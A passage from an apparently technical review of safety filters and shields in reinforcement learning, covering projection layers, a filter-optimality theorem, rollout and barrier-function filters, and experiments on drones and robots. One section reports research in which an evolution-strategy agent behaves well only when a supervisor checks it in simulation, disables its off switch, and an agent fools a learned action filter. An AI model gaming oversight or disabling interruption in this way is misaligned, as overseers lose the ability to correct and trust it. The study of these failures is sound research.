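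Differentiating through the layer also took much longer. With TD3, training took 3.6 times as long on the navigation task, about 6 times as long on the pendulum and about 12 times as long on the other two tasks. The increase was smallest on the navigation task because the layer only had to check whether an action lay in a given set. In the other tasks, it had to check whether all the states the system might reach next lay in a safe set.

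Markgraf and colleagues consider the plain first approach a strong starting point, especially when a good penalty weight is hard to find. They recommend the improved second approach when the extra reward justifies the computing time.

### Results on other robots

Kasaura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms with ten random seeds each and similarly found that training on proposed actions, with a penalty for violations, did about as well as specialised methods. Training soft actor-critic, which uses a stochastic policy, on proposed actions gave the most consistent results.

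Differentiating through the projection was so slow that it could be tested on the larger robots only with small training batches. On a running robot with a power limit, it scored 7,306 and the simple approach scored 6,787, both with a penalty. On a walking robot, the simple approach did better, scoring 3,767 to 3,292. These limits concern what the motors can deliver, not collisions, so the results tell us more about learning under corrections than about danger.

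In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues treat their learned filter as part of the environment. They use a stochastic policy and don't penalize it when the filter corrects its actions. They hold the filter fixed during each policy update and retrain it as learning continues. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk while avoiding a protected area, the policy was safe in 99.95% of cases and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. The policy evidently learned well through the filter on this task without a special remedy for aliasing.

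### Algorithms that ignore corrections

All these methods aim to make the policy adapt to the layer. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that some standard algorithms don't adapt at all. They extend the usual decision problem with a rule that sets the probability of executing each action, given the state and the policy. The rule may depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent a human supervisor who inspects a policy before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) draws a similar model as a causal graph and makes explicit that the policy chooses actions based only on the state, without observing the modification.

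Suppose the algorithm records the executed action a. Q-learning then moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) over a′.

Q-learning's update uses the maximum value over all next actions, including those a layer would block. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best without the layer.

Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. If this is the action the policy proposes, Sarsa also ignores the layer. If it is the action the agent executes, Sarsa accounts for future corrections but still chooses its current action as if the layer would not change it. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, adapt to both current and future corrections.

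A safety layer might slow a robot to a crawl in a narrow corridor, while an open route is slightly longer. Q-learning sends the robot into the corridor because that route would be faster at full speed. Sarsa trained on executed actions takes the open route, but it may still propose driving at full speed near a wall.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the job earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the job, with a penalty of 3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs gave the same result. The last column follows from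 the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa with proposed actions | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with executed actions | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

A policy that always chose reality and completed the job honestly would earn a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only in simulation, where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter.

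Ignoring modifications to actions isn't always safer. In one grid world, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning, which ignores the modifications, left the switch alone, while the evolution strategy disabled it. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning drank the whisky and the evolution strategy avoided it.

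Designers can influence this behaviour by choosing which action to record. If they record the proposed action, Q-learning treats the layer as part of the world and learns to allow for its corrections. Recording the executed action may suit a designer who plans to remove the layer later and doesn't want the policy to rely on it.

This second option is limited in practice because Langlois and Everitt's proof for Q-learning requires the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly. A strict layer never lets the robot execute 0.9 near a wall, so the algorithm has no data from which to estimate that action's value there. The proof also covers only problems small enough to store every value in a table.

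## A proof that safety and task performance can be learned separately

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety layer, which they call a safety filter, need not leave an agent with a worse policy, even though it blocks some of the actions the agent might try. If the filter changes every dangerous action and no others, an agent that trains through it can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The proof takes only a few lines, and its practical value depends on how close real filters come to the one it assumes.

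### The largest safe set and the perfect filter

The designer first defines a margin function g(s) that is negative in states that must never occur, such as a collision. These states make up the *failure set*.

The *largest safe set*, written Ω*, contains all the states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. If a robot that can't steer is driving towards a wall and needs 1 metre to stop at its current speed, the edge of Ω* for that speed is 1 metre from the wall.

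An action is safe if every state it might lead to, however unlikely, is also in Ω*. If a gust of wind could push the robot any distance, even rarely, no state would be safe and Ω* would be empty. Designers therefore have to assume an upper limit on disturbances.

A perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions in every state s of Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the task policy proposes.
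- φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action is already safe.

Under the definition, the filter may replace an unsafe action with any action that keeps the robot in Ω*, such as braking or projecting the unsafe action onto the set of safe ones.

Oh and colleagues then compare two decision problems. In the *safety-critical* problem, the agent maximises its expected return and must avoid failure with probability 1. In the *filtered* problem, the agent may propose any action a, and the filter φ counts as part of the environment, so the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)) and the next state depends on φ(s, a) instead of a.

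### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem has three parts:

- Safety: if every episode starts in Ω*, the robot stays there throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm tries.
- Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem.
- Optimality: if a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered problem, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is safe and comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

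The robot starts in Ω*, and at each step the filter executes a safe action that keeps it there, so it never leaves Ω*. Convergence follows because a fixed filter makes the filtered problem an ordinary decision problem with its own rewards and transition rules.

For the optimality part, let V(s) be the best value that the agent can achieve from state s. In the filtered problem it satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] },

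and in the safety-critical problem it satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

As a ranges over all possible proposals, the values of φ(s, a) are exactly the safe actions. The first condition on the filter guarantees that its output is always safe, and the second lets the agent execute any safe action by proposing it. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of executed actions. Since γ is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values agree in every state. As with projection layers, a policy has the same return whether we treat the filter as part of the world or as the last step of the policy.

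Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 at its goal and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A short passage delays the reward by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A detour delays it by four steps, so it is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561. A third route runs along the edge of a staircase and brings the reward at once, but the robot falls in 5% of attempts. If a perfect filter replaces the staircase route with the detour, proposing the staircase is worth 6.561. If the filter replaces it with the passage, proposing the staircase is worth 9. Either way, the best value among the three proposals is 9, the same as for an agent that considered only the safe routes.

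The learning algorithm has to store the proposed action, since Q-learning, for example, ignores the filter if it stores the executed one.

Before this proof, Hsu and colleagues had stated in their 2023 review that a perfect filter turns a safe decision problem into one in which the task policy can ignore safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar theorem for a shield that limits how likely the agent is to choose risky actions. An optimal policy in the shielded problem yields a safe policy for the original problem, with a return close to the best possible. The proof by Oh and colleagues is new mostly because it combines strict safety, continuous states and the convergence of standard learning algorithms. This is narrower than their claim to have the first proof that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce long-run performance.

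### What happens when the filter is wrong

If a filter wrongly closes the short passage, the agent can only take the detour. The best value it can reach is then 6.561 instead of 9, a loss of 27%. The agent still converges, but to the best policy that this filter allows, so further training will not recover the loss.

A needless restriction doesn't reduce performance if the best safe policy wouldn't have used the blocked actions. For example, closing the detour would leave the value at 9. The 2018 layer's stricter limits did little harm in Ball-3D for the same reason. At the other extreme, Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot can stay safe among fixed obstacles by never moving, but a filter that enforced this would also keep the robot from completing any task.

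If the filter instead wrongly allows the staircase route, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may learn to prefer that route. Even if a fall ends the episode without any reward, the staircase route has an expected reward of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, compared with 9 for the passage. Policy optimisation can therefore lead the robot to take a dangerous route that the filter missed whenever its expected reward is higher than that of the safe alternatives.

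Perfect filters are unattainable for most robots, because exact reachability calculations don't scale and learned filters have gaps near obstacles. The theorem gives no bound for an almost perfect filter.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield that does not need the robot's equations of motion but in return allows a small probability of failure. The method starts with a simple backup controller and a region where that controller is known to keep the robot safe. It learns how the robot moves with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The shield allows a proposed action only if the backup controller would then very probably return the robot to the region within a fixed number of steps.

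The probability of a failure over a whole run is at most the sum of the probabilities allowed at each step. To keep this bound at 1% over 1,000 steps, the shield can allow only 0.001% per step. A stricter tolerance gives a stronger guarantee but makes the shield reject more actions, which leaves fewer policies to choose from. The method also needs the backup controller and its region before training starts, and that region may be much smaller than the full set of safe states.

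### Predicting a value or simulating an escape

Oh and colleagues tested two approximations to a perfect filter. Both have a fallback policy trained to keep the robot as far from failure as possible, but they evaluate proposed actions differently.

A *value-based* filter uses a learned safety value which, like LatentCBF's critic, estimates the lowest future margin g under cautious behaviour. If the value is high enough, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action. This takes one pass through a network, but an error in the network's estimate can let a dangerous action through.

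A *rollout-based* filter simulates an escape instead, as the background simulation of Kiemel and colleagues does. It accepts a proposed action only if the fallback policy would then bring the robot to a known safe state within a fixed number of steps, without failing on the way. For a car among fixed obstacles, standing still is such a state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced this scheme as model predictive shielding. A poor fallback policy doesn't make the filter unsafe, because the filter accepts an action only after finding an actual escape, but it does make the filter find fewer escapes and reject more harmless actions. With the best possible fallback policy and the whole of Ω* as the known safe region, the filter becomes perfect.

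A rollout can also be too cautious because it looks for an escape too early. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The robot is safe only in a side pocket or at the goal, and its fallback policy is to drive to the pocket and wait.

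The usual check tests whether the robot could still get back to the pocket after one more step towards the goal. It therefore makes the robot turn round before the point where it could no longer get back in time, even though it could reach the goal in time from there. A method called gatekeeper checks whether switching to the fallback would be safe at some moment in the next 10 seconds, so it can approve driving all the way to the goal.

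Over five trials, the task controller stayed in charge for 55.3% of steps with the one-step filter and 87.5% with gatekeeper. The robot reached the goal only with gatekeeper. In a highway scene, the one-step filter forced unnecessary lane changes and left the controller in charge for 67.5% of steps, compared with 100% for gatekeeper. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the task controller's action wherever the one-step filter does. When they tested the possible switching times in parallel, gatekeeper was also about as fast as the one-step filter in the hallway, at 1.30 milliseconds per decision.

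Both filters kept the robot safe, so a safety test alone would not have distinguished them. The task controller in these simulations was fixed. An agent trained with the one-step filter in place might learn better timing, but it could also become permanently unable to reach its goal, like the robot with the closed passage.

### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues ran their experiments in Safety Gymnasium, using a simulated car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed goal without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must stay inside the wall. The pillars and walls never move.

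They trained soft actor-critic (SAC) through each filter and compared the results with plain SAC and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). For plain SAC, a violation ended the episode, which gave the agent an indirect reason to avoid violations. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations during training on either task. With the value-based filter, it had fewer violations than with plain SAC or CPO, but still had some because of errors in the learned safety value. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and plain SAC had the most on Circle.

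Neither filter reduced the final return. On Goal, both filtered policies did at least as well as plain SAC, while CPO was far behind after the same number of steps and caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than the others. CPO matched plain SAC and the value-based filter, again after longer training.

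The theorem doesn't predict the filtered agent's lead on Circle. An unfiltered agent can choose any policy that a filtered one can, so with enough training it should do at least as well. Plain SAC must not have reached the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that high speed near the wall causes many crashes in early training, and that the filter prevents these wasted attempts. On Goal, the car can often drive straight to the goal without meeting a pillar, so the filter had fewer crashes to prevent and helped less.

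The violation counts exclude violations that happened while the filters were being trained. Training the fallback policies and safety values took 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as training the task policy on Goal and 13 times as many on Circle. A designer with a good simulator may not mind, but a robot that had to learn its filter in the real world would have its accidents during this phase.

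The rollout-based filter also had favourable conditions. Nothing moved except the car, so stopping was always a safe option, and a filter in a simulator can check what will actually happen. A real robot would have to rely on a model, which may be wrong about how people and objects will move.

The experiment is a limited comparison with integrated training. CPO was the only constrained method tested, and unlike SAC, it can't reuse old data, so it usually needs far more steps. CPO's networks also had 64 neurons per layer, against 256 for SAC. A Lagrangian version of SAC would have been a closer match because the filtered policies also used SAC. The results support the claim that a filter need not reduce performance, but they don't show that policies learn faster when safety is trained separately.

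### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem covers the end of training but not the speed of learning, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. In practice, an agent may stop improving long before it reaches the best policy, for example because of action aliasing.

The choice of replacement action matters here, although it makes no difference to the theorem. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fallback policy with no knowledge of the task hinders learning. A robot that brakes in front of every obstacle collects plenty of experience of standing still and little of driving round. They measure the harm as *recovery regret*, the expected value of

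V*(s) − Q*(s, a_fallback)

over the states the robot visits, counted as zero wherever the fallback doesn't take over. V* is the best value from state s, and Q* is the value of taking the fallback's action once and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the filter answers a proposal of the staircase route with the detour, the regret in that state is 9 − 6.561 = 2.439. If it answers with the passage, the regret is zero.

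Their method keeps the usual rollout check but replaces the fallback's action with a planned one. When the check rejects a proposal, a planner searches for the sequence of n actions that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

and considers only sequences in which the fallback policy could rescue the robot from every state along the way. The last term comes from the task policy's own critic and stands for everything beyond the planner's horizon. The policy also learns from the planned actions, and from a large penalty for each rejected proposal. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the recovery regret shrinks exponentially as n grows, but so does the speed of planning, since the work grows exponentially too.

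On 13 simulated tasks, policies trained with the planner-based shield triggered the shield 76% less often than those trained with ordinary model predictive shielding, and earned 29% higher returns. Both shields accept the same proposals, and the ordinary shield would have accepted any action the planner chooses if the policy had proposed it. The best achievable policy is therefore the same with both shields. The 29% difference must come from what the agents learned, so a gap this large can remain at the end of training even when the theory predicts none.

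The planner makes the layer less independent of the task. Engineers could reuse the rollout check for a new task, but the planner needs that task's reward and a critic trained on it.

### Keeping and reusing the filter

The guarantee applies to the task policy and the filter together. If the filter always replaces the staircase route with the passage, both proposals earn 9, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and may learn to propose the staircase. The robot would then take the passage whenever the filter is on, but drive along the stairs if engineers removed the filter after training. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the policy with the filter it trained with.

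Hsu and colleagues note that even a perfect filter can cause chattering near the edge of the safe set. The theorem guarantees only a high return, so it doesn't rule out chattering unless the reward penalises it.

A designer can use one filter for any number of tasks, as long as the world responds to actions in the same way and the same things count as failure. A cleaning robot could keep its filter when it starts to carry letters. But if it carries heavy boxes, its stopping distance grows and the largest safe set changes. If the owner decides that the robot must also stay off a new carpet, the failure set changes, and the old filter will let the robot drive onto the carpet.

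Oh and colleagues didn't test this kind of reuse. The Goal and Circle tasks gave the car different sensor readings and had different margin functions, so each task needed its own filter. They also chose the value-based filter's threshold separately for each task, looking for a high return and few violations, so the reward had some influence on the filter.

### What is left of the case for integrated training

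The theorem shows that training safety separately need not reduce long-run performance. When failure is never acceptable and a perfect filter exists, no integrated method can achieve more reward in the long run than a policy trained only to maximize reward with that filter in place. An integrated method can still be better if it learns faster or produces a better filter, or if the designer is willing to accept some failures.

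The theorem assumes that a safety filter already exists, so it does not refute the argument that joint training gives the filter better data. But its convergence guarantee requires a filter that does not change, so the guarantee does not apply to joint training.

When a designer limits the expected cost instead of forbidding failure, a perfect filter can rule out the best policy. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The best policy takes a risky action half of the time and earns a reward of 0.5. A filter that evaluates each action by itself would block the risky action, so the agent could never find this policy.

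ProSh instead adjusts the probabilities of actions. The agent has a budget for expected future cost, and a safety critic estimates the lowest possible future cost of each action. If the agent's choice would exceed the budget, the shield shifts some of the probability to the safest known action. For example, suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 0.5, the agent proposes an action with an expected cost of 1, and a safe alternative has a cost of 0. The agent then takes the proposed action with probability 0.5 and the safe one otherwise.

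Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove what the theorem for perfect filters leaves open, namely how much an imperfect safety critic can cost. If the critic's error is never more than Δ, the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 could raise the cost by as much as 2. Like other guarantees for learned filters, the bound depends on the worst error. The paper also proves that, in environments without randomness, the best shielded policy approaches the best policy that stays within the cost limit as the error shrinks.

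The critic affects the bound only through its accuracy, so the bound is the same whether engineers train the critic before the policy or alongside it. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained the critic and policy together. On a Safety Gymnasium task where the Point robot must reach goals, ProSh kept the average cost below the limit. CPO earned more reward but exceeded the limit.

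## Training with the layer, or adding it afterwards

Oh and colleagues prove their guarantee for a policy that keeps the filter it trained with. Engineers may instead switch a filter off after training to save computing time, or add one to a policy that trained without it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it, and that a policy trained without one may never learn to be safe by itself.

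Most experiments on this question use layers that engineers derived from equations of motion and known limits. These layers miss few dangers, so differences between the policies mostly reflect whether the layer was present during training or added afterwards.

### Removing the filter after training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, wanted a humanoid robot to move safely without a filter, because its computing power is limited and its sensors are noisy. They first studied a simpler task, in which a simulated robot crosses a walled area to reach a goal. The positions of the start, the goal and the obstacles are random, and the robot sets its velocity v directly. Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, and ∇h the direction in which this distance grows fastest. The filter enforces the barrier condition

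∇hᵀv ≥ −αh.

This is the usual rule for a control barrier function, with a constant α that sets how fast the robot may approach from a given distance. If a proposal breaks the rule, the filter executes the proposal's projection, v_safe, instead. The formula is the same as for the 2018 layer with one active constraint, except that the sensitivities are exact rather than learned.

The barrier condition assumes continuous time, but a simulator moves in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps the distance is at least (1 − αΔt)ᵏ times its starting value, minus an error that becomes negligible as the steps get shorter. This error is zero for a flat wall, so with α = 1 and steps of 0.005 seconds, a robot that starts 1 metre from the wall is at least 0.37 metres away after one second.

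Yang and colleagues also add a safety reward to the task reward:

r_safe = min(∇hᵀv + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Both parts are zero when the proposal satisfies the barrier condition and negative otherwise. Suppose the robot is 0.2 metres from an obstacle and proposes to approach it at 0.7 metres per second, with α = 1 and σ = 0.5. The first part is −0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5. The correction is 0.5, so the second part is e⁻¹ − 1 ≈ −0.63. The sum has a weight of 100 in the navigation task, so the robot loses about 113 points for this proposal. It gains 20 points for a step at full speed straight towards the goal and loses only 1 for hitting an obstacle.

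The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the filter performed equally well when it was on. When it was off, the policy trained with only the filter failed in most environments and did worse than the policy trained with neither.

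During training, the filter-only policy could head straight for the goal and let the filter steer it around obstacles. As in the staircase example, it received the same reward for proposing a dangerous action as for proposing the filter's correction. It never collided, so its training data contained no collision penalties. The policy trained with neither did hit obstacles and was penalized for it.

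The safety reward penalizes such proposals, and the policy seems to have learned to avoid them mostly from that penalty. With the filter off, the policy trained with both succeeded in only 8 more environments per 1,000 than the one trained with the safety reward alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap was larger when random noise disturbed the robot's movement, with the policy trained with both succeeding 91.7% of the time and the other 87.6%. The filter was more useful during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

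The experiment doesn't show what happens when engineers add a filter afterwards, because Yang and colleagues tested the last two policies only without one.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with the filter and the safety reward, and ran it without the filter in the real world. It kept clear of obstacles even when the operator's command would have taken it into one. For climbing stairs, h was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The robot climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, but with a policy that lacked the barrier terms, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. They also changed the rewards for foot clearance and contact force, so the barrier may not account for the whole improvement.

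### Fading the filter out

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, found the same dependence with a different learning algorithm. Their agent steers a wheeled robot around one obstacle to a goal. With a filter on throughout training, it learned to reach the goal from any starting position. When they switched the filter off, the robot drove through the obstacle, in simulation and on real hardware. The agent's critic gave high values to positions inside the obstacle, which the agent had never visited during training.

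They had more success when they weakened the filter gradually. Near the obstacle, the robot executed a weighted blend of the filter's action and the policy's, much as Grbic and Risi's agent had, and the filter's weight shrank to zero over 5 million training steps. The agent first learned to reach the goal, and after 1 million steps its critic looked almost the same as the permanently filtered agent's. As the filter faded, the agent collided with the obstacle and its critic learned negative values for it. By the end, the agent earned the highest possible reward without the filter and could drive back out of the obstacle if it entered. This schedule gives up protection late in training, so it suits a simulator better than a robot that can break.

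When this agent was penalized for deviating from the filter's action but the filter was not active, it learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The safety reward in *CBF-RL* worked well without an active filter, but that robot also earned reward for every bit of progress. Guerrier and colleagues rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal, and deducted 10 points for a collision without ending the episode. Plain soft actor-critic didn't learn the task under these rewards either. Adding the filter after training kept the robot away from the obstacle most of the time, but it still never reached the goal.

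### A drone that tracked well with its layer off

A policy doesn't always come to depend on its layer. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, trained simulated quadrotors to follow a moving target. The layer corrects the three torques that rotate the drone and leaves the total thrust alone. It limits the predicted roll and pitch to 60 degrees and also prevents tumbling through a condition on

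V = ½q₁‖e‖² + ½q₂‖Ω‖²,

where e is the error in the drone's tilt, Ω is its rate of rotation, and q₁ and q₂ are weights. V must shrink at a rate of at least cV, where c is a constant. This is a *Lyapunov condition*, which requires an energy-like quantity to keep falling.

The tilt limits and the Lyapunov condition give five linear constraints on three torques, and at most three independent constraints can be active at once. One version of the layer tries all 26 possible combinations of active constraints and keeps the smallest valid correction, much as Dalal and colleagues suggested for cases where several are active. A faster version approximates this correction.

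The table gives the average sideways tracking error in centimetres. None of the policies trained on the circle. All three used PPO, and the row labelled PPO is for the one without a safety layer.

| Policy | Training path, layer on | Layer off | Circle, layer on | Layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | 15.7 | – | 16.5 |
| Approximate layer in training | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Exact layer in training | 6.9 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

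Switching the layer off made almost no difference, and both policies still tracked far better than plain PPO. Cesareo and colleagues explain that the layer had kept the drone out of positions it could not recover from, so more of its training data came from useful flight.

The contrast with the filter-only policy in *CBF-RL* probably comes from the task. Flying the circle requires a sideways acceleration of about 3.2 metres per second squared, which a drone gets by tilting about 18 degrees, so rewarding accurate tracking does not push the policy towards the 60-degree limit. In *CBF-RL*, an obstacle often stood between the robot and its goal, so the task reward encouraged the policy to propose dangerous actions.

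Cesareo and colleagues conclude that the policies had internalised the constraints. But with the layer off, they report only tracking error and reward, which don't show whether the drone would stay within the 60-degree limit after a bad start. Even with the exact layer on, the drone's roll reached 99.9 degrees when it started far from its path, compared with 116.9 degrees with plain PPO. The solver had always found torques that satisfied its constraints, but perhaps the motors could not deliver them, since the optimisation problem doesn't limit the size of a torque.

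A poorly designed layer can also make training worse. One variant enforced the Lyapunov condition by scaling all the torques down. When the drone was far off course and most needed the torques, this reduced them almost to zero, and the error on the circle rose to 56.9 centimetres. The paper doesn't test plain PPO with a layer added after training, so it can't show how much of the improvement depended on having the layer from the start.

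### A drone that had to press against its limits

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made that comparison with another simulated drone, whose figure-eight path extended slightly beyond the area its safety limits allowed. A standard figure-eight of that size would also have required a peak speed of about 2.5 metres per second, above the safety limit of 2. The filter used an accurate model of the drone to check that it could stay safe over the next 20 steps.

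Some policies trained without the filter and received a fixed penalty for each violation. Others trained with the filter, received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and began every episode in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
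| Without filter | 0 | 200 | 222 |
| Without filter | 0.01 | 208 | 229 |
| Without filter | 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| Without filter | 1 | 199 | 207 |
| With filter | 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| With filter | 1 | 214 | 31 |
| With filter | 10 | 211 | 211 |
| With filter | 100 | 202 | 202 |

At correction penalty weights of 0.1 and 1, the policies trained with the filter were almost useless without it. At a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, though the unfiltered returns varied widely. The penalty, which designers also use against action aliasing, therefore strongly influences how much a policy depends on its filter. But every policy still violated the constraints when the filter was off.

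Adding the filter after training made little difference to the final return here. The best policy trained without the filter had a return of 210 once it was added, compared with 214 for the best policy trained with it, and the standard deviations were about 14. The filter had a much larger effect during training. About 0.2% of training steps violated a constraint with the filter, compared with 67% to 83% without it. The fastest filtered version also reached 80% of its final return in about a seventh of the training steps that the fastest unfiltered version needed, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

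Chattering depended on the penalties used in training as well as on when the filter was added. The policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty moved most jerkily once the filter was on. Training with the filter and a correction weight of 1 roughly halved the rate at which the motor commands changed, but training without the filter and with an ordinary violation penalty of 1 reduced it even further.

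On a real drone with the filter on, a policy trained without the filter or a penalty for violations achieved a return of 264 out of a possible 375. Training with the penalty raised this to 312, and training with the filter raised it to 316. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that adding the filter after training harmed the unpenalised policy more here than in simulation because a less accurate model made the filter more cautious. The more a filter changes a policy's actions, the more the flight differs from the policy's unfiltered training.

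A policy's dependence on its filter does no harm if the filter always stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. Zhang and colleagues also keep *FAITH*'s filter in use after training.

### Imitating an expert through the layer

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) compared training a policy with the layer to adding the layer afterwards, using a simulated drone in narrow mazes. The policy learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. An expert controller with access to the map flew the drone, and the policy learned to reproduce the expert's accelerations from laser range measurements, the drone's velocity and the next waypoint.

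The permitted accelerations at each moment form an ellipse with centre u₀, given by E(u) ≤ 1, where E(u) = (u − u₀)ᵀM(u − u₀) and the matrix M sets the ellipse's shape. Projection onto an ellipse has no simple formula, so the layer approaches the answer in ten steps. It starts at the centre and repeats

u ← u − γ[u − a + 2mE(u)ᵏ⁻¹M(u − u₀)],

where a is the proposed action and k is the number of the step. The part u − a pulls u towards the proposal, while the last term pushes it back towards the centre, more strongly near the edge. Findeisen and colleagues prove that with suitable values of m and γ, every step stays inside the ellipse. Stopping early therefore gives a less accurate correction but never a forbidden action.

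In one dimension, suppose the permitted range is −1 to 1 (so u₀ = 0 and M = 1) and the proposal is 2. With m = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the first step gives 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 2 + 0) = 1, which is the exact projection. At the second step, the pull and the push cancel, so u stays there. Long, thin ellipses need more steps. In a test on about 740 forbidden proposals, the average distance from the exact projection was about 1.4 metres per second squared after one step and 0.1 after ten.

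One policy was trained through the layer, mainly by matching the corrected action to the expert's. The other was trained without the layer, by matching its own proposed action to the expert's. Each combination flew six new mazes from six starting states with three training seeds, for 108 flights. The table gives the number of flights that reached the goal, followed by the number that touched a wall. The rest ran out of time.

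| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Layer off | Trained without layer, layer added | Layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 / 0 | 78 / 6 | 60 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 20,000 | 90 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| About 83,000 | 96 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 102 / 0 |

With the smallest training set, the policy trained with the layer reached the goal 102 times, and the policy given the layer afterwards reached it 60 times. The second policy had no wall contacts to prevent in these flights, so adding the layer only reduced its arrivals, from 90 to 60. In one bend, the added layer stopped the drone. The laser scan and the waypoint then stayed the same, so the policy kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept correcting it to zero. At that point, the policy trained with the layer proposed a different sideways acceleration, which left enough forward motion after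 the correction.

With more training data the order reversed, and adding the layer afterwards gave 102 arrivals with both larger sets, against 90 and 96 for training with it. These differences are less certain than they would be if every flight were independent. Every count in the table is a multiple of six, the number of starting states, so the six flights of each policy in each maze probably tended to succeed or fail together. If so, each column contains only 18 independent results, and the early layer led 17 to 10 with the smallest set but trailed 15 to 17 and 16 to 17 with the larger ones.

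Removing the layer lowered arrivals for every policy that had trained with it, by 24 or 36 flights. A policy can therefore come to depend on the layer in imitation learning too, even when the loss includes a term, with a tenth of the main term's weight, that compares the policy's own proposal with the expert's action.

A larger test showed that adding the layer after training can prevent collisions. On 72 more mazes, the policy trained without the layer on the smallest set touched a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer to that policy prevented all 18 contacts, but again fewer flights reached the goal overall. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall. Adding the layer to the untrained policy prevented all wall contact, but no flight reached the goal.

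In this experiment, training with the layer changed the policy's loss but not the states in its data, because the data came from the expert's flights. A policy that acts with the layer during training also visits the states that the layer's corrections lead to, and can learn how to continue from them.

### How a late layer's errors can grow

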